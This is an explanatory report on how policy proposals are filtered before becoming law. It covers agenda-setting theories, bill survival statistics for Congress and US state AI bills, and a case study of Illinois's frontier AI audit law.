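# How policy proposals are filtered: why few get serious consideration, and what that means for AI safety measures

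## From idea to law: the stages and the terms

A policy proposal is a course of action that a government could adopt, stated openly or in a document, whether or not anyone has drafted it as a bill. Governments receive far more proposals than they can examine. Most lapse before they are adopted, usually without any official deciding against them. For example, a committee may never schedule the bill, or a deadline may pass. Political scientists call the early part of this selection agenda-setting. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) starts from the observation that there are almost unlimited problems and solutions, but governments take up very few of either.

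### One proposal, from paper to statute

The idea that outsiders should audit the companies building the most capable AI models illustrates the stages, because it became law in one American state after failing in another. The policy paper *From Principles to Rules* (July 2024) recommended that independent third parties test frontier AI systems (the most capable of their time) for dangerous capabilities and conduct governance audits to verify what developers claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) later proposed giving auditors deep access to non-public information. A proposal at this stage can fail simply because no official reads it, and there is no record when that happens.

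New York's legislature did pass an audit duty in the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier developers, but the duty then disappeared during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Accounts of what remained differ. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first grows large enough to fall under the law, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to the Illinois duty in New York or California law. In both accounts, New York does not require a yearly audit.

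In Illinois the proposal had two bill numbers. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first, SB 3312, in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that the Senate set a committee deadline, extended it three times, and on 22 May sent the bill back without a vote to its Assignments Committee, which controls the movement of bills. Anyone who read only that page would conclude that the proposal had failed.

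By then its substance had moved to SB 315. That bill was introduced in January 2025 as a technical change to the short title of a lending statute, as Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation was introduced* records. It was a placeholder, a bill with almost no content that legislators can fill in later. An amendment then replaced its entire text with the AI safety act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table traces the audit duty's progress in Illinois, based mostly on the dated history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

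| Stage | Who could have dropped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Legislators, by filing nothing | Edly-Allen filed SB 3312 on 3 February 2026 |
| Design | The drafters, by leaving audits out | The synopsis of SB 3312 mentions no audits; SB 315 as passed requires one every year |
| Release | Senate Assignments Committee | Released SB 315 on 7 May 2026, after it had lain idle for 13 months |
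| Senate committee | Executive Committee | Backed the replacement text 13–0 on 13 May and a further amendment 13–0 on 20 May |
| Senate vote | The full Senate | Passed 52–5 on 21 May |
| House timetable | The House, by keeping to its rule on notice of hearings | Suspended the rule 66–29 on 25 May |
| House committee | Executive Committee | Approved 12–0 on 26 May |
| House vote | The full House | Passed 110–0 on 27 May |
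| Signature | Governor JB Pritzker | Signed on 6 July |

The bill could have lapsed more easily than the lopsided votes suggest. It reached the House ten days before a deadline of 31 May, and its narrowest vote was on a rule about notice. The official record also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. On the day the Senate sent SB 3312 back to Assignments, it used the same rule to send back a rival bill that would have shielded developers from some liability, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* shows. A count of dead bills would treat the two alike, even though the contents of SB 3312, unlike the rival's, had already passed the Senate under another number.

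The proposal also became narrower on its way into law. The 2024 paper proposed that outsiders test the models as well as check the company's claims. The Illinois audit checks only whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework fully, satisfy the auditor and still release something risky. The audit requirement begins only on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

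### What counts as being considered

The *governmental agenda* is the set of problems officials are paying attention to at a given time. Speeches, general hearings on a subject and the filing of bills are evidence that a problem is on it. The *decision agenda* is the shorter list of proposals awaiting an actual decision. When a proposal joins it, there is usually a dated record, such as a committee's voting list or a chamber's calendar. SB 315 joined the decision agenda on 7 May 2026, when the Assignments Committee approved it for consideration and the Senate put it on the calendar for third reading, the stage of final passage.

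*Serious consideration* is a stricter test of what officials do with a proposal. It requires an official body with power over the matter to spend scarce time deciding it. A hearing on the proposal counts, as does a committee session to draft or amend the text, or a draft prepared by the government itself. Filing a bill does not count, since a single legislator can do it. Neither does collecting co-sponsors; SB 3312 had ten and never came to a vote. A committee vote counts only if the proposal was in the bill at the time. For example, the Senate's Executive Committee approved SB 315 by 11–0 in March 2025, but the bill then concerned the name of a lending law, so that vote does not count.

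Some cases are borderline. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Senate's committee on AI and social media that her company was open to a coordinated approach by the states. The committee had SB 3312 before it and could have advanced the bill, so the session probably counts as serious consideration. But general testimony about who should regulate AI is weaker evidence of that than the May votes on particular amendments.

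### The garbage can and the three streams

The most widely used explanation of why proposals move from one of these stages to the next began as a theory of universities. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have unclear preferences, do not fully understand how their organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive separately in these organisations, and a decision depends on which of them happen to come together, rather than on people starting with a problem and then looking for a remedy. The paper compares a meeting to a garbage can into which participants tip problems and solutions, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer".

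The three built a computer simulation of this, in which an organisation has ten decision makers, ten decisions to make, twenty problems and twenty time periods. In each period, every decision maker puts all their available energy into the open decision nearest to completion among those they may join. A similar rule attaches problems to decisions. A decision is made once the energy put into it covers the requirements of all the problems attached to it at that moment.

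Across 324 runs, which varied the workload, the distribution of energy and the rules of access, the organisation left on average only one of its ten decisions unmade but 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. About 40 per cent of decisions resolved a problem. The others were made quickly, before any problem was attached to them, or after their problems had moved to another decision. Where the rules ranked problems by importance, the organisation solved a quarter of the minor problems that arrived late, against 44 to 48 per cent of the rest.

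These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, which Cohen and colleagues took mainly from studies of universities, so they are not evidence that legislatures behave the same way. The simulation does show that an organisation can be busy and clear nearly everything on its list of decisions while most problems go unsolved, even if nobody obstructs anything.

The political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy. He reduced the model to three streams, largely independent of one another. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) gives a clear summary.

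The problem stream contains conditions that people may come to see as problems because an indicator worsens, an accident draws attention or an existing programme disappoints. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, was working in this stream when he cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and recombine proposals, often for years, and the proposals that last tend to meet criteria such as feasibility and tolerable cost. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces a passage in which Kingdon compared this community to the primeval soup where molecules collided. The politics stream consists of governments, parties, interest groups and the perceived public mood.

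A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. A *policy entrepreneur* is a person or group that invests time and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. Wisor is a plausible example. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a wave, because they can prepare to act when a window opens but can't open one themselves.

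In practice, the theory means that a proposal generally has to exist before attention arrives, because attention moves fast and drafting is slow. This fits what happened in Illinois, where the Senate voted ten days after the replacement text was filed. The legislature could hardly have written a frontier AI law from nothing in that time, but it had Edly-Allen's February bill and the enacted laws of California and New York to copy from.

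Studies that apply the streams usually rest on interviews. Young, Shepley and Song (2010), in *Understanding Agenda Setting in State Educational Policy*, analysed interviews with 151 people involved in reading policy in California, Michigan and Texas to learn how the teaching of reading had become a leading state issue in the late 1990s. Between 63 and 70 per cent in each state mentioned a crisis, symbol or other focusing event, and 57 to 79 per cent mentioned organised political forces. Only 16 to 29 per cent mentioned the national mood. Governors influenced both which issues came up for decision and which solutions received serious attention. But reading had reached the agenda, and the researchers had chosen states whose governors were active on it. Without a comparison issue that failed, the percentages show how participants explain a success, but not whether the same factors were absent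 when other issues failed.

### From a place on the agenda to a decision

Kingdon wrote about how issues get onto the agenda, which leaves out much of what happened in Albany and Springfield. In 2015 Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer divided the process into two steps. In the first, an agenda window opens and a policy entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem, which produces a worked-out proposal ready for decision. This opens a decision window, and a different person, the *political entrepreneur*, takes over. The political entrepreneur holds an elected leadership position and has to assemble a majority, using concessions, package deals that tie several measures together, and manipulation of how colleagues see the choice.

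This division helps explain what happened to the audit duty in New York. The duty got through the first step, but negotiators dropped it in the second, when they settled what the final law would contain. A proposal's supporters can therefore persuade the government to act without getting the clause they cared about into the law.

Øvald (2023), in *Advancing the multiple streams framework for decision-making*, accepts the two steps but disputes what passes from the first to the second. She studies the Norwegian oil fund, using official documents and 26 interviews with leading politicians and officials. A political majority and economic experts had long rejected ethical investment rules for the fund. She argues that a commitment to do something reached the decision stage with its content still open. On her account, specialists and problem definitions still matter after an issue gets onto the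 agenda, because the proposal is still taking shape. SB 315 falls between the two versions, since the Senate had a complete text on 11 May but Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May. Øvald's revision seems the safer general rule because it allows for a finished proposal without requiring one, although a single case cannot show how often commitments arrive unfinished.

### The charge that the framework fits anything

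The most common objection to Kingdon's theory is that no outcome could prove it wrong. If a bill passes, the analyst reports that a window was open, and if it fails, that the window had closed or one of the streams was not ready. The political scientist Paul Sabatier complained that analysts bring in windows after the fact to explain the outcome. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, attribute the problem partly to convenience, since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study. They examined 41 articles, most of them from a specialist's list of good examples, and found few that engaged in any depth with wider theories of policy.

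Even the central term, the policy window, has no settled definition. Herweg and colleagues hold that a window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream, but never in the policy stream. Cairney and Zahariadis say that changes in the acceptability of a solution can also help open one, which looks like the policy stream, and Zahariadis is an author of both works. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, adds the presence of policy entrepreneurs, which would mean that entrepreneurs help create the windows they are supposed to wait for.

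Cairney and Zahariadis concede much of the criticism and answer it with five propositions, which in plain words run as follows:

1. People are more likely to treat an issue as a problem when an indicator they value changes suddenly, when it affects many people, or when a focusing event occurs.
2. A proposal becomes available when the specialists in the field find it feasible, affordable and compatible with their values.
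3. Officials are more receptive to proposals they regard as their own, that suit the national mood and that powerful interest groups oppose only mildly.
4. Policy entrepreneurs succeed more often when they persist, have access to centres of power and build lasting coalitions.
5. An issue's chances rise when skilled entrepreneurs show officials, during an open window, that an available and well-regarded solution would deal with it.

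The first three propositions can be proved wrong, provided that researchers score proposals before they know the outcome. That is harder than it sounds. In Illinois, the trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress objected to the bill or to its audit duty, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers it would regulate, supported it. An analyst who knows that the bill passed will call this mild opposition, but could have used the same line-up to explain the bill's failure if it had failed. The fifth proposition still depends on recognising an open window, and Cairney and Zahariadis describe the last two as broader and still metaphorical. Their reply makes the framework testable but does not test it. A proper test would need to include proposals that failed as well as those that passed.

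The framework also does not settle which of four rival explanations accounts for most of the filtering. The first is that proposals survive on merit, because they are workable and suit the problem better than the alternatives. The second is that officials' attention is limited, so they consider only a fraction of what reaches them, and good and bad proposals alike lapse, mostly unexamined. The third is that those who stand to lose from a proposal use their power to keep it from reaching a decision or to remove the parts that would bind them. The fourth is that proposals advance by chance, when a problem, a finished text and a willing politician happen to coincide, while equally good proposals with equally able supporters fail because of bad timing.

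## How many proposals survive each stage

Counting failed bills can show at which stages they fail, but it cannot show whether the main cause is low merit, limited attention, obstruction or bad luck, since each of these would make bills fail. The basic measure is the *survival rate*, the share of proposals entering a stage that pass it.

### Bills in Congress

Each US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires. The table shows how far bills got in two complete Congresses and in the first year of another.

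| Congress | Introduced | Got past committee | Passed a chamber | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–19) | 13,556 | about 1,500 | about 950 | 443 (3.3%) |
| 117th (2021–23) | 15,231 | about 1,500 | about 1,000 | 365 (2.4%) |
| 118th, first year only (2023) | 10,762 | 486 | 172 in the House, 76 in the Senate | 34 (0.3%) |

The totals for the 115th Congress come from Ballotpedia's *An analysis of legislation in the 115th Congress* (2019), and those for the 117th from Heidenreich's *US 117th Congress Data Exploration*. The committee figures for both are estimates. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) count about 550 senators' bills per Congress that cleared or bypassed committee, and more than 700 House bills that reached the Senate. About a quarter of the House bills that get past committee die on the House floor, so more than 900 must have got past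 committee. Volden and Wiseman's figures also imply that about 950 bills cleared a chamber, so the 758 measures that Ballotpedia lists as "passed" in the 115th Congress cannot be all those that did.

In the 117th Congress, roughly one bill in ten got past committee. Two thirds of those passed a chamber, and 36 per cent of the bills that passed a chamber became law. Most bills fail in committee, usually because the committee never acts on them.

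Bills are filtered again when they cross to the other chamber. Volden and Wiseman found that between 56 and 61 per cent of the House bills that reached the Senate died there without any action, not even a hearing. A majority of the House had already approved these bills, so lack of merit is a weak explanation for so many deaths. The share was highest in the 116th Congress, when different parties controlled the two chambers, which suggests that party conflict explains some of the deaths. But the share was still 56 per cent when one party controlled both. House bills that got through a Senate committee rarely died on the Senate floor. 54 did in the 115th Congress and 24 in the 117th.

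The last row of the table shows how misleading a rate can be before a Congress has finished. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) lists 34 laws for the first year of the 118th Congress. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 240 more for the second, some of them signed after the Congress had ended. Committees also filed more written reports in the second year, rising from 486 in 2023 (Congressional Record, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2024) to 830 in 2024 (Congressional Record, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2026). These figures only approximate the number of bills leaving committee, since committees can release a bill without writing a report.

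The current Congress, the 119th, had enacted at least 96 laws by 9 June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *What Happened in Congress on Tuesday?* (2026). Congress numbers its bills in order, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists House bill 9922 and Senate bill 5135, so members had introduced about 15,000 bills by early August. The 96 laws equal about 0.6 per cent of that total, and the term still has months left.

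Nobody seems to publish a full count of this Congress's AI bills. Steptoe, a law firm, lists only selected topics, and American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* gives no total. The nearest figure comes from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which counted 107 AI bills in the previous Congress in 2024. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's list contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images published without consent.

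### AI bills in the states

The states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, published the following totals in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 634 | 1,208 | +91% |
| AI bills enacted | 99 | 144 | +45% |
| Share enacted | 15.6% | 11.9% | −3.7 points |

The share of bills that became law fell by about a quarter, but the number of laws the states passed rose by nearly half. A falling passage rate therefore doesn't show that legislatures are doing less. It may only mean that more legislators filed bills on a popular subject. The rate is useful to someone sponsoring a bill, but a company that has to comply with the new laws needs to know how many passed.

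*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), gives the best count for 2026. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. If the second half of the year accounts for the same share of laws as it did in 2025, the 2026 total will be about 143.

Few of these laws resemble the frontier AI acts of California, New York and Illinois. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require. Sixty-seven deal with deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates (they set up study groups, for example), and 22 bind only public bodies. Only 28 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and two of those are frontier AI laws. The 11.9 per cent rate for "AI bills" is therefore weak evidence about the chances of an AI safety bill.

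### Why the counts differ

Several organisations counted state AI bills in 2025, and their totals range from 56 to 1,208. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *The State of State AI* (2025), counted only bills likely to create direct obligations for companies. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) reports two more counts, from a Vanderbilt University database and a tracker run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) also reports a count of private-sector bills by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

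| Count for 2025 | Bills | Enacted | Rate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | Anything related to AI, including self-driving cars and budget items |
| Vanderbilt database | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% | All AI bills active in 2025, to 11 August |
| NCSL | 589 | not given | not given | Private-sector AI bills, including those in US territories |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | Bills likely to bind companies directly |
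| IAPP tracker | 56 | 6 | 10.7% | General duties on private organisations, to July |

The trackers' figures differ mostly because they define AI bills differently. The Future of Privacy Forum, for instance, left out changes to criminal law, which excluded many deepfake bills. CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021, but AI is the main subject of only 38. Some differences can't be explained by one definition being broader than another. The Vanderbilt database has fewer bills than MultiState's but 50% more laws, so the two must have included different bills.

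Bills carried over from one year to the next also complicate the count. MultiState notes that 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and that 23 of them let bills from 2025 continue. A bill can then be counted as introduced in one year and enacted in the next. Illinois's SB 315 is an extreme case. It was introduced as a placeholder and later became an AI safety act, so a literal count would include it among the state's AI laws but not among the AI bills introduced.

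Trackers also stop counting on different dates. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws from 1,136 bills as of 21 November, and both numbers rose before the year ended. The Future of Privacy Forum counted bills that had passed both chambers as successes while governors in California and New York were still deciding whether to sign some of them.

Advocates can choose the count that supports their argument. Opponents of state regulation cite the thousand or more bills as evidence of an unworkable patchwork. Winters and Weiland, who write for the Consumer Federation of America and favour regulation, cite the six laws in the IAPP tracker. Both figures are accurate, but the narrow counts are the better guide for AI safety measures, and they give a survival rate of about one in ten.

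### What kinds of AI bill pass

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between types of bill. It uses a tracker kept by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to sort 386 state AI bills from 2025 into three themes and record each bill's status on 20 October. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", mainly governments' own use and oversight of AI, 44 had passed (38.6 per cent). The pass rate was 15.5 per cent for bills on transparency and trust, the largest group, and lower still for bills protecting individuals.

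The gap between governance and transparency bills narrows when pending bills are excluded. Sixty-four governance bills were still active and six had failed, and 88 per cent of those with a final result had passed. About 80 per cent of the transparency bills were still active, and nearly 80 per cent of the rest had passed. Governance bills did better mainly because a larger share of them had reached a final result. Many of the "active" bills died a few weeks later in states that don't carry bills over to the next session.

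The tracker's coverage is also open to doubt. An earlier analysis by the same team found that bills against non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material were the most numerous, but that none had yet become law. MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws for the year. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the team's analysis came first, but a gap that wide suggests that the tracker missed laws or classified them differently.

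Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass because they meet little ideological resistance, and that transparency bills stall because legislators struggle to balance competing interests. Their formal analysis cannot explain why one type of bill does better than another, because it compared states with one another. It looked for combinations of six state characteristics, such as income and the governor's party, that went with bills passing, failing or staying active. Governance bills could equally pass because they cost companies nothing, or because many require little. MultiState's breakdown fits either explanation, since 49 of its 144 laws bind only public bodies or nobody.

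### Correcting the raw rates

None of these rates accounts for bills that overlap with others, bills introduced without a sincere aim of making law, or bills whose provisions are enacted under another bill's number.

In Congress, supporters of a proposal often file matching bills in the House and the Senate, only one of which can become law, so counting bills gives a lower survival rate than counting proposals. The consumer-protection part of Steptoe's tracker lists 27 measures, 12 of which have both a House and a Senate bill, making 39 bills in total. Two of the 27 are successive versions of the NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of a person's voice and likeness, which leaves 26 separate proposals. One measure has become law, so the survival rate is 1 in 39 by bill and 1 in 26 by proposal. In an extreme case of duplication, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills in one day in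 March 2023, about 5 per cent of everything introduced in Congress that year. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, count them as one.

Other bills are meant to send a message. Rhinehart notes in *Policy Dimensionality and Sponsorship Patterns* that members of Congress face few limits on how many bills they introduce, and can use one to show voters or donors where they stand without intending it to pass. Such bills can reach a vote. In an abstract in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*, Christian Fong and Nicolas Hernandez Florez describe "cover bills", which party leaders bring to a vote knowing they will fail, so that members can take a hard line before accepting a compromise. In two survey experiments, primary voters thought better of a legislator who compromised if that legislator had first voted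 for a cover bill.

Sponsors rarely admit that a bill is insincere, so the number of such bills is hard to estimate. But even if half of the bills in the 117th Congress were never meant to pass, the passage rate for the others would be only 4.8 per cent instead of 2.4.

The largest correction is for text that becomes law inside another bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) used software similar to a plagiarism detector to search two decades of legislation for complete bills whose text Congress had inserted into other bills that became law. It calls the inserted bills "hitchhikers". The same three researchers' LegBranch article, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of all the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. Counting them doubles the number of members with at least one success, and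 the added successes go disproportionately to the minority party and to members without leadership posts. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

One reason is that floor time is scarce and party leaders keep much of it for their own bills. Another is that the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a senator's tax proposal has to be added to a House bill. Casas Salleras and colleagues also think that hitchhikers are more likely to be judged on their merits because they attract less attention, although their counts don't test that.

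In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues looked for bills substantially embedded in other laws over 30 years and found that more bills now become law this way than on their own. Counting these bills would at least double the survival rate of a bill in the 117th Congress, to about 5 per cent. Their estimate is conservative in one respect, since it leaves out bills inserted only in part and bills from earlier Congresses.

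Many bills that become law inside other bills make almost no visible progress themselves. Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. One passed the House and none became law on its own, but Volden and Wiseman found the language of at least 11 in other laws, several of them in the annual defence bill. Two AI bills, Senator Gary Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act and Senator Joni Ernst's AI ACCORD Act, also became law largely inside other measures. Steptoe's tracker still lists the SAFE BOTs Act, on chatbots and minors, as merely introduced, although the House passed a package containing it on 29 June 2026.

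Anyone who matches bills by their text must choose how much of it has to match. The website GovTrack requires about a third of a bill's provisions, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. A bill could meet that threshold without the clause its supporters cared about most. Matching text also doesn't prove who had the idea, because both bills may have been copied from the same draft. The Center for Effective Lawmaking reports that Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws to their first appearance in Congress, but couldn't identify a sponsor for about 15 per cent of them because they had entered so late.

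Few comparable counts exist for the states, though legislatures there also commonly fold bills into other bills. In Connecticut, amendments turned a one-section bill on building permits into a 22-section housing bill. The expanded bill included ideas from 12 other bills, five of them in full, according to Inside Investigator. Those five would appear as failures in a raw count even if their full text became law.

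### Estimating the odds of one bill

The passage rate across thousands of bills is a starting point for estimating one bill's chances, but the estimate first needs a definition of success. Suppose an Illinois senator files a bill requiring frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors. Success could mean that this particular bill becomes law, or that the audit requirement becomes law in any bill by the end of the two-year session. Supporters usually care about the second, which is the definition used here.

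An estimate of a bill's chances should start from the enactment rate in the legislature concerned, because rates vary far more between states than between broad policy topics. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (Van Erven, 2026) found that the 15 states that passed the most laws enacted between 20 and 36 per cent of bills, depending on the topic. By 17 August 2026, Colorado had enacted 69.7 per cent of its bills, California 34.6, New York 8.9, Illinois 8.3 and Minnesota 1.1.

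A high enactment rate does not necessarily mean that proposals succeed easily in that state, because the filtering may happen before bills are introduced. Montana enacted nearly half of the bills introduced in 2025, by van Erven's count. But the Montana Legislature's *Analysis of Bills Data in LAWS* (2025) records 4,258 requests for draft bills, of which only 1,759 led to a bill. About 18 per cent of requests led to an enacted bill. A policy paper or a response to a government consultation is at an earlier stage than a drafting request, and the Illinois rate would overstate the chances of either.

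The Illinois audit bill starts with an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of becoming law. Bills that bind companies, as this one does, passed at 9.5 per cent on the Future of Privacy Forum's count, against 11.9 per cent for all AI bills on MultiState's. That suggests multiplying the estimate by about 0.8, which gives 6.6 per cent. If bills are enacted as part of other bills as often in Illinois as in Congress, the chance that some version becomes law in any bill is about twice that, or 13 per cent. New York's negotiators dropped their audit duty and Illinois's kept theirs, so one half is a reasonable guess for the chance that the duty survives negotiation. The audit duty then has about a 7 per cent chance of becoming law, or one in 15.

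The adjustments for hitchhiking and negotiation are weakly supported, so a range of 3 to 15 per cent would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. Writing down each step still helps, because a reader who disagrees with one number can replace it and keep the rest.

The estimate should change whenever the bill clears a stage. The figures below are for the 117th Congress. The first row combines Heidenreich's totals with Volden and colleagues' finding on embedded bills, and the other two rows come from Volden and Wiseman.

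| Where the bill stands | Becomes law on its own | Becomes law on its own or inside another |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in either chamber | 2.4% | about 5% |
| Senate bill past committee | 29% | 47% |
| House bill that has passed the House | 28% | 40% |

A bill that gets past committee is therefore roughly ten times as likely to become law as one that has only been introduced. Clearing committee is probably the most important single piece of news about a bill. The proportions are probably similar in states where committees also kill most bills.

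A bill's chances also vary with its sponsor and whether it has support from both parties. Senator Marco Rubio introduced 251 bills in the 118th Congress, of which two became law. Gary Peters, who chaired a committee, introduced 152, of which 15 became law and ten more were largely incorporated into other laws. A study of 401,720 state bills, summarised by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that bipartisan support was generally associated with success. But legislators may seek partners from the other party for bills that already look likely to pass, so adding a co-sponsor may help less than the association implies.

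Some adjustments overlap. In the Vanderbilt data, 30 per cent of AI bills became law in states that Donald Trump won in 2024, against 13 per cent elsewhere. The Illinois rate already reflects how that state's legislature works, so someone who starts from it should not also mark a bill down because Illinois voted Democratic.

A proposal's chance of success also depends on how much time it has. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, and the state enacted a narrower one the next year. If some version of the Illinois bill had a 13 per cent chance in each of three independent sessions, it would have a 34 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower because the sessions are not fully independent: whatever blocked a bill once may block it again.

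Illinois did enact an audit duty in 2026. That doesn't show that the 7 per cent estimate was too low, since events with a 7 per cent chance happen about one time in 14. To check the method, a forecaster would have to estimate the chances of many bills when they are filed, then see whether about 7 in 100 of those given a 7 per cent chance become law.

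## Getting officials to attend to the problem

Most bills that fail do so because a committee never acts on them, and one explanation is that officials have limited attention. The leading theory of how they divide it is *punctuated equilibrium*, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once.

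### Why policy moves in jumps

According to the theory, officials receive more signals about problems than they can process, so they concentrate on the few issues that look most urgent and under-respond to the rest. Policy on a neglected problem then falls further behind each year. When something finally draws officials' attention to the problem, they have years of inaction to make up for and may overreact. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, point out that officials who adjusted a policy a little each time the problem grew would have no backlog that required a large, sudden change.

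Legislatures add further delays. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, compare these to the friction that holds plates of the earth's crust still until the pressure is great enough to cause an earthquake. In their simplest model, R = bS − C, where S is the strength of the signal, b the benefit of responding to it, C the cost of reaching a decision and R the resulting change in policy. Policy doesn't change until bS exceeds C. The equation explains delay but not overreaction, because C only makes the response smaller. Policy jumps because signals build up while nobody acts on them.

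Their main example is Social Security, the US system of public pensions. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor changes to it, although two presidents urged reform, advisory commissions supported it, and committees in both chambers held hearings and approved bills. Members introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943. In August 1950 a single law raised benefits by 77 per cent. Spending, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 3 per cent the year before, and it grew by 25 per cent the next year and 37 per cent the year after. The case for expansion had been strong throughout, since it would have brought in money that the wartime government badly needed, so the merits of expansion do little to explain why reform came in 1950 rather than 1942.

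To find out whether the pattern was general, Jones and colleagues calculated the annual percentage change, after inflation, in each category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2000 and pooled the changes into one distribution. If budgets responded in proportion to many independent pressures, the changes should form a bell curve. The distribution had far too many tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many enormous ones to fit that curve.

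The usual measure of this shape is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value generally means long periods of stability broken by large jumps. The team calculated kurtosis for several kinds of political activity.

| Changes in | Kurtosis |
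|---|---|
| Party vote shares in House elections | 3.7 |
| Number of executive orders | 9.8 |
| Number of *New York Times* stories on a topic | 10.2 |
| Number of laws on a topic | 23.8 |
| Number of House hearings on a topic | 29.3 |
| Federal budget authority | 85.3 |

The scores broadly rise with the difficulty of getting a decision. A newspaper can easily move to another topic, whereas a law needs both chambers and usually the president. The biggest exception is executive orders, which Jones and colleagues ranked as harder to produce than hearings but which score about the same as news stories. Hearings are another exception, because they are much easier to arrange than laws but come in even sharper bursts. Someone with a proposal may therefore see a committee ignore the subject for years and then hold a run of hearings on it.

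The distribution shows that policy moves in jumps, but not why. Jones and colleagues could not observe the information reaching officials, and they argued from theory that it should roughly follow a bell curve. If real problems arrive in bursts, as wars do, policy would jump even under a fully attentive government. The distribution also cannot distinguish limited attention from deliberate obstruction, because pressure builds up in either case. Its exact shape is uncertain too. The team concluded that budget changes follow a power law, a curve with many extreme values. Jones and two co-authors later warned about the method in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020).

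Other researchers objected that yearly figures hide slow change. Spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, for example, rose fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion dollars in 2014. Segal and Baumgartner tested the objection on 3,699 yearly changes in 60 budget categories between 1947 and 2014. Of these changes, 65 per cent belonged to runs of four years or more in the same direction. But the changes within those runs were as uneven as the rest, with a value of 0.58 on a version of kurtosis for which a bell curve has a value of 0.12. A budget can therefore move in the same direction for years but by very uneven amounts.

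### Events, and groups ready to use them

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. What happened next depended on the event and on who was already working in the field. Some groups used an event to widen the debate, while others tried to limit it.

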